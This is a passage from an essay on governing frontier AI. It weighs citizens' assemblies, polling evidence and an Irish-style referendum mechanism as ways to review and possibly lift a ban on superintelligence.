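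To avoid a repeat of Romania's annulled election, the guardian should publish its evidence and reasons, and companies, scientists and ordinary citizens should be able to challenge them in court. Martin and Kelly (2026) maintain in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that it is possible to constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check, which would give a court firmer evidence than a company's word. Some evidence would have to stay secret because it would help people build the banned system. British courts deal with secret evidence in terrorism cases by appointing a security-cleared lawyer to contest it on the affected person's behalf, which is worse than an open hearing but much better than no hearing.

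### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

These safeguards do not specify who should carry out the review. Companies and governments have too much at stake, and a panel of experts would revive the charge of elitism. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

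Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Tang designed the assembly to solve a problem of trust. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the industry should pace its most advanced work, but neither company can safely slow down alone, and neither can the United States or China. Landemore and Tang compare this to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag, which they all prefer, if everyone keeps to his post, but one who doubts the others will leave to catch a hare by himself. The hunters need assurance more than a ruler, and Landemore and Tang think that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government, but Landemore and Tang hope that an assembly could.

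The comparison to a stag hunt is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that every government would prefer a ban that all of them keep. A government that wanted to dominate the others, or thought that it alone could control superintelligence, would prefer to win the race. No witness could reassure its rivals, because their worries would be justified.

An assembly might be better suited to reviewing a ban than to stopping a race. The *Statement on Superintelligence* requires public support, and somebody has to find out whether it exists. Polls are the obvious method. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The range is wide partly because each pollster asked a different question. An earlier poll,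 in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, found 64 per cent against developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, apparently because only 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo, but people who don't support the status quo may not oppose a race. Members of an assembly would at least hear the evidence and one another's objections before they answered.

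Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks citizens' assemblies are good at deciding how much risk a society should bear, and at judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. For emergencies, Xiyue suggests that an assembly limit in advance what officials may do. Under a ban, scientists would then report how reliably people could overrule a new system, and the assembly would decide whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

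Size is a problem too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that such assemblies have usually had only tens or hundreds of members. The 40 members of a Swiss assembly (report on EPFL's website) made 20 proposals and remarked that AI may be developing too fast for politics to keep up. A world assembly of 1,000 people, chosen in proportion to population, would have about 170 members from China and 40 from the United States. The Chinese members probably could not safely contradict their government, and American voters probably would not accept the result.

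Landemore had published a faster plan in August, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She would start with a worldwide consultation through the AI companies' chatbots, because nobody else can reach a billion people quickly. Online deliberation would follow, and then local and national assemblies leading to a global one. She concedes that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, and cites an *Economist* investigation that found AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the countries surveyed. She answers that early constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That reply works for an ordinary constitution, but not for a decision to lift the ban, which might leave nobody able to correct a mistake.

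The August plan is also hard to reconcile with the independence that Landemore and Tang ask for in September, since the companies would run the machines that collect and summarise people's views. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* points out that work on randomly chosen assemblies, including Landemore's, has inspired AI companies to fund research on democracy, and it criticises how far this approach dominates the field. It also describes such assemblies as meeting for a limited period, which suggests a practical weakness, because an assembly that has disbanded cannot check whether anyone followed its advice. Democracy Without Borders records an earlier proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas for an assembly that would join or replace OpenAI's appointed board. That assembly would have lasted longer, but it would have been part of the company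 it was supposed to control.

The result would not bind anyone either. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. Those consequences can be small. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. Ireland did better by linking its assembly to a referendum. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing a constitutional restriction on abortion, and the next year voters removed it by about two to one.

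A ban on superintelligence could follow the Irish model. After each review, the assembly would publish a recommendation, and parliament would have to vote on it within a fixed time. If the assembly recommended lifting the ban, parliament could do so only by voting for repeal twice, with a general election in between, as Sweden does to amend its constitution. The election would let voters stop a repeal they did not want while they could still be sure that their votes counted.
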